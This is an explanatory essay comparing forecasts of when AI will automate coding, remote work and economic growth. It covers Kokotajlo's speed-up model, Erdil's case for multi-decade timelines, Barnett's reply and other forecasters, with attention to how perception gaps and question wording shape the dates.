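The group behind AI 2027 has since moved to a model without a list of gaps. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model combines three estimates of the date, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers. The forecasters trust the last estimate most.

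In its simplest form, the method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast, that this excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

or until about spring 2028.

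The forecast is sensitive to the current speed-up from AI, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 times, from a METR study, would put the automated coder in 2030. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, which would put it about 13 months away, but Kokotajlo thinks employees probably overestimate the speed-up.

Kokotajlo also compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If it continues at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He takes some confidence from the agreement between methods, though the same people chose the inputs for all of them. A colleague's version of the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which the colleague lowered to 60% to account for what the model leaves out. Lifland also still adds time for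 unknown problems, because he now thinks his 2030 judgement for the superhuman coder looks better than the 2028 date from his first model. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

A measured speed-up has an advantage over a list of gaps because it already reflects any weakness that makes agents less useful to engineers, whether that is poor sight, bad memory or something nobody has named. But the trend may not show a bottleneck that hasn't started to matter. The full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, because the forecasters find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some of them forever. One forecaster suspects that the agents' judgement and alignment could become the limit if they improve more slowly than technical skill, and that the trend would then slow. Poor sight could have the same effect in any research that still needs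 people to look at things.

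## The case for multi-decade timelines and the replies to it

Ege Erdil thinks AI will keep turning out to lack abilities that nobody had listed, and that this will put off its largest effects for decades. After working on forecasts at Epoch AI, he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He expects automation, but later than some in the industry do. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years. That April, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

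Erdil's timelines have shortened considerably. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, he expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 40 years, while Ajeya Cotra gave 13 years and Daniel Kokotajlo gave 4. In early 2025, in a recorded debate with Barnett, his colleague at Epoch AI, he gave 30 years for a similar question. Soon afterwards he told Patel that AI would be able to do "literally everything" a remote worker does by around 2045. In 2026, *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, still used 2045 as its example of a long timeline.

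Erdil also forecasts when the US economy will grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, compared with 2% to 2.5% in early 2025. This outcome is closer to transformative AI in the sense of an industrial revolution. His median in the debate was 35 years, or about 2060.

### Which trend to extend

People often argue that AI has improved so fast that little can be left to do. Erdil replies that they are extending a trend without specifying which one. No benchmark measures how far AI is from automating all remote work. Workers' share of US income has barely moved, and extending that trend would imply a timeline of a century or more.

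He prefers revenue, especially that of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry and publishes quarterly accounts. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Including the rest of the world, he estimates that AI revenue would have to be about $20 trillion a year for all remote work to have been automated. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

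Erdil doubts that rapid revenue growth will last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth slowed tenfold. Nvidia's growth had already become roughly linear, with annual revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. The table shows how much a slowdown matters if revenue has to double seven times, from about $156 billion to $20 trillion, and the first doubling takes a year.

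| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 15% | 12 years |
| 25% | 19 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (linear growth) | 127 years |

Erdil thinks a fall of about 30% is the most plausible. He also writes that any slowdown would put the date decades away. That claim is too strong, since a 15% fall gives 12 years.

Erdil's $20 trillion threshold is also questionable, because it makes sense only if AI costs about as much as the people it replaces. If a company replaces a $100,000 employee with a $10,000 AI, AI revenue rises by only $10,000, so AI could automate all remote work while earning far less than $20 trillion.

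### Workers that cost as much as people

He does expect this, at least at first. Because of Moravec's paradox, he thinks AI's advantage in speed and cost will shrink as it takes on tasks that evolution prepared people for. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation. In 2025 they were less than ten times faster at multi-step research tasks.

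Results from 2026 partly support him. On the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra was only two to three times as fast as a person, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost roughly what a person might earn. But Astra took about half as long as the model before it, so AI's advantage on a task can grow quickly once AI can do the task at all.

Erdil concludes from this that automating remote work will take an enormous amount of computing power. He estimates that a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or roughly 10<sup>25</sup> for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, the equivalent of four million brains. Matching all human brains would take 2,500 times as much computing power, or just over 11 doublings.

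*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) lists Epoch AI data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, it would match the capacity of all human brains in 2031, or in 2033 if it doubled every nine months. Erdil's date is later mainly because of what the chips would cost. Computing power equal to one brain rented for about $2 an hour in 2025, so 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second would have cost about $175 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces. Erdil calculates that in 20 years chips will be cheap enough for $10 trillion a year to buy ten times the computing power of all human brains.

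That standard is demanding, because only a minority of people work remote jobs, and only for part of the day. A lower standard would give an earlier date even if the rest of the calculation were right.

### Knowing what to do and failing to do it

Erdil's timelines are long mainly because he saw no rapid trend in what he calls agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something goes wrong. In his debate with Barnett, his main example is Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had been trained on many guides to the game and could have told a stuck player how to get out of the cave at Mount Moon, but it spent days stuck there. When a door led somewhere unexpected, a model would often conclude that the game was broken rather than that it had chosen the wrong door.

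He also describes two small puzzles that test common sense. In one, a model must find a password hidden in one of several numbered files, and pays a dollar for each command. The instructions say that if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. Since only the file with the password has anything in it, that file must be the last one, but even reasoning models opened files at random. In the other puzzle, the password could be in any of ten files. Opening a file costs $1 and finding the password pays $3. The search takes about five tries on average, so the best choice is not to play, but models usually played and lost money.

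Neither puzzle requires sight or a long memory. Erdil does list "genuine multimodality", the ability to use images and sound as readily as text, among the abilities AI may lack. But it is one of several, so his forecast is not mainly about vision.

People tend to overlook such abilities because nearly everyone has them. In his 2024 essay on Moravec's paradox, Erdil predicts that AI will automate a task sooner if the gap between an average person and the best, given equal training, is wider. Chess computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software progress to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. Evolution would probably not have left such a wide gap in a skill that mattered for survival. By contrast, most people can assemble flat-pack furniture, and few are vastly better at it than the rest.

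By this rule, he expected AI to automate mathematics, research, software engineering and digital art early, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. The order has held so far, but it was not a bold prediction, since reasoning models were already good at mathematics and code by the end of 2024. Driving doesn't fit well, because it depends heavily on perception, yet Waymo was already running a driverless service. This somewhat supports the doubts in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* about using the paradox to make predictions.

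### Why the tasks that remain hold back growth

Two tasks are complements if doing more of one is worth little without more of the other. Erdil and Barnett discuss the Duke of Wellington's remark that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 soldiers to a French army. Ten Napoleons in the same army would not have been worth 400,000, because the army would still have needed soldiers, food and guns. Erdil thinks the same is true of mathematicians and star researchers. Research also needs many things that an AI mathematician doesn't supply.

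Suppose every product needs desk work and physical work in fixed proportions, and 46 of every 100 workers do desk work. (Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages.) AI then does all the desk work, however much is needed. If the 46 desk workers stay idle, output doesn't rise, because the other 54 were already fully occupied. If all 46 learn physical jobs, 100 people do the physical work that 54 did before, and output rises by a factor of 100/54 ≈ 1.85. It can't rise further until machines do physical work too.

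An 85% rise would add about 6.4 percentage points a year to growth if it took ten years, 3.1 points if it took 20, and 2.1 if it took 30. Added to ordinary growth, only the 10- and 20-year cases would push annual US growth past 5%. So even complete automation of remote work might not produce the growth that Erdil describes, which helps explain why he expects that growth later.

Real economies are more flexible than this, and economists allow for it with a formula in which the strength of the link can vary. Let *x* be the amount of work done on automated tasks and *z* the amount done on all others, both measured relative to today, and let *a* be the weight of the automated tasks. Output is then

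$$Y = \left(a\,x^{\rho} + (1-a)\,z^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The tasks are strong complements when ρ is far below zero. If ρ is negative and AI makes *x* unlimited while *z* stays at 1, output rises to at most $(1-a)^{1/\rho}$. With *a* = 0.46, the limit is 1.17 times today's output at ρ = −4, 1.85 times at ρ = −1 (where the formula is the same as Amdahl's law) and 3.4 times at ρ = −0.5. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no limit. How much a visual gap holds back growth therefore depends on how easily the economy can substitute other tasks for those that need sight.

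Erdil has doubts about a software feedback loop for the same reason, since AI research also needs chips for experiments. He doubts that even a hundred times as many researchers in 2010 could have figured out that transformers would work best, because people learned this by training large models. He gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms will speed up tenfold for a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubles.

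Even so, Erdil is far more optimistic about AI's economic effects than many economists. He guessed that AI would make output about 5% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. He contrasts this with a well-known paper in which Daron Acemoglu estimated the gain at about half a per cent after ten years.

### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett expects growth above 5% in 10 to 15 years, which is 20 to 25 years earlier than Erdil does. He agrees with much of Erdil's argument and also expects AI to change the economy by doing huge amounts of ordinary work rather than by assembling geniuses in a data centre. They disagree mostly about how many abilities are missing and how quickly AI will acquire them.

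Barnett argues that AI has gained major abilities quickly: complex games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, then mathematics and reasoning. If only a few abilities are left, AI would gain them within 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replies that computing power grew about a billionfold over that period, and that only about another thousandfold increase was likely by 2030, which might be enough for one more ability.

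Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder, gave Patel both versions of this rule. AI had gained one major ability about every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in computing power. He suggested that AI might still lack long-term coherence, agency and full multimodal understanding. At one ability every three years, it would have all three around 2034. At one per thousandfold increase, it would need a billion times more computing power, but Besiroglu thought only 1,000 to 10,000 times more was feasible before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. The second version therefore supports a date decades later than the first.

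Progress since then fits the faster count better. AI has improved quickly at computer use and at understanding everyday scenes, even though the world's AI computing capacity grew only about fivefold between spring 2025 and August 2026. But AI hasn't mastered either ability as completely as it mastered chess, since agents still fail most long office tasks and models still misread many scenes.

Barnett also warns against extrapolating from AI's economic effects to date. If a job needs several abilities at once, AI may add little until it gains the last of them, and then add a great deal. Erdil accepts this point. Complementary tasks can therefore keep growth slow for years before it suddenly speeds up.

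Neither Barnett nor Erdil thinks better vision has to come first. Barnett thinks AI that could stay coherent over a long job would be hugely valuable even if it handled images no better than it does now. Erdil agrees that such AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, but says explosive growth would need more. He also gives a better than 80% chance that a trillion tokens showing models making and carrying out plans could easily be enough to fix agency. If so, the obstacle is a lack of data rather than the lack of a new idea, and Erdil may be closer to Barnett than his dates suggest.

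### Workers much faster than people

In an online discussion of Erdil's essay, one critic objected that it leaves out AI that is much faster and smarter than any human. If a civilisation's cleverest member were only as clever as today's average person, and everyone in it thought 50 times more slowly than we do, its technology would surely advance much more slowly than ours. By the same reasoning, the critic argues, a few hundred thousand AIs, each smarter than any person and running at 50 times human speed, would do the work of more than ten million people and should transform many industries.

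Speed also affects which work AI does first. Companies can already pay extra to run a model faster. If fast AI is especially valuable in research, they will use it there before it is cheap enough for ordinary office work. By the time AI can do every remote job, it may already far exceed human ability in the fields where companies used it first.

Another participant replied that Erdil could accept all of this. He expects AI to be neither much faster nor much smarter than people when it first automates remote work, and he says little in the essay about what happens afterwards. He could also believe that progress would slow greatly if researchers were slower, but that faster researchers would soon run short of chips. That would require today's balance between researchers and chips to be close to the point where extra thinking stops helping, and it isn't clear why it would be.

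### What 2026 can test

Erdil didn't expect progress in algorithms to speed up much until AI had automated a large part of the economy. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate is evidence against his view, though a doubling is far short of the tenfold speed-up he gave a 10% chance.

His claim that AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work has held up better. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial. OpenAI's agents finish about half of research tasks that take a few hours, and the best agent completes about two in five freelance projects acceptably. These measures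 differ too much for a close comparison, but they don't show that AI is far better at AI research than at other work.

Another test is success at unfamiliar games, which Erdil told Barnett would change his mind more than revenue growth would. Astra partly meets this test by mastering the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games are turn-based and use simple grids, while Patel's guests had in mind any new game on Steam, an online shop where many games have realistic, moving scenes. If a model mastered ARC-AGI-3 but failed at Steam games, that would suggest that the obstacle had become sight or reacting in time, rather than agency.

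Erdil also expected one more major ability to arrive by 2030 and guessed that it would not be agency. Agents can now finish software tasks that take a person a week and have nearly mastered short office tasks, while their visual perception has lagged behind. Agency has improved sooner than he guessed, at least on work that a program can check.

### Other forecasters and what they think is missing

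Kokotajlo forecasts much earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and the group's timelines got slightly shorter later in the year. His forecast does not treat perception separately, so weak visual perception would change his date only if it made agents less useful to software engineers.

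Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise concerns AI research, and gives just under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate it by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes an even earlier date from Anthropic, which officially expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics but looks further from it in biology, since the best model in VIALS-AA misread about a third of the scientific images.

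Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant AI that could do any economically valuable knowledge work as well as a person. He listed perception among the missing abilities, along with using a computer and continuing to learn after training. He didn't think any of these was impossible to fix, but he expected fixing them all to take about that long. Computer use has improved faster than that suggests, but models still don't learn lasting lessons from their work.

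Toby Ord's median estimate, as of July 2026, is that AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science will arrive in 2038. His 80% range runs from about 2029 to beyond 2126, and he warns against assuming that different capabilities will arrive together. He thinks AI mostly lacks skill at work without quick, checkable answers. An AI that learned to run a café by trial and error, as models learn mathematics, might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Ord also doubts that AI can yet choose important research questions or invent new concepts. Better vision would help with some of this work, but AI would still lack quick feedback to learn from.

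| Forecaster | Outcome | Median date | Role of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI more useful for coding than a company's engineers | By about mid-2028 | None of its own |
| Karpathy | AI that can do all knowledge work | About 2035 | One of several gaps |
| Barnett | US growth above 5% a year | 2035 to 2040 | Less urgent than long-term coherence |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world and double the pace of science | 2038 | Not singled out |
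| Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 | One of several gaps |
| Erdil | US growth above 5% a year | About 2060 | Also needed for physical work |

The entries for Karpathy, Barnett and Erdil date from 2025, and many forecasters have since changed their minds. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked prominent forecasters who had published at least two dates for roughly the same outcome. Most moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, and several then moved to later ones during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. They were all responding to much the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

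### How the wording changes the answer

Forecast dates can depend heavily on the question asked. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*.

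An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year difference between the answers probably arose because the second question made people think of whole jobs, including the odd duties that a list of tasks leaves out. Both questions asked what machines would be able to do, not whether employers would use them, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap. The survey also asked about narrower visual and physical milestones, such as recognising an object after seeing it once, folding laundry and wiring a new house. It predates the reasoning models of 2024 and later developments, so its dates are now better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of when AI will reach these abilities.

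Forecasts for the next few years are just as sensitive to how powerful AI is defined. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple a median forecast when the date is only a few years off. She defines the full automation of AI research as the point at which a leading company would slow by less than 25% if it fired its technical staff. At an earlier milestone, adequacy, AI could only just make progress without people. Poor visual perception might not prevent adequacy, since agents could make slow progress using text, but it could still slow a company by more than 25%, which would fall short of full automation.

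### Where the disagreement comes from

The earliest and latest dates are far apart largely because they are forecasts of different events. Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder is about 32 years before Erdil's date for 5% economic growth, but Erdil expects 15 years between AI that can do all remote work and growth above 5%. An automated coder could arrive in 2028, and growth could still stay below 5% for years while companies built robots and power stations.

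Disagreement about vision matters less than these dates suggest. None of these forecasters treats vision as the main obstacle to automating AI research or office work. Vision matters more to Erdil's growth forecast, because an economy that has automated its desk work still depends on mechanics, builders and nurses. Someone who thinks research AI could quickly solve robotics will expect that dependence to end soon. Erdil expects it to last longer, because robots need factories and data from the real world.

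The clearest disagreement about speed is between Erdil and Barnett, who forecast the same outcome and share most of their assumptions but differ by 20 to 25 years on when it will happen. Since their debate, progress on computer use and everyday scenes has been closer to what Barnett expected. This progress is weaker evidence about growth, because growth also depends on physical work, about which the scores provide much less information.
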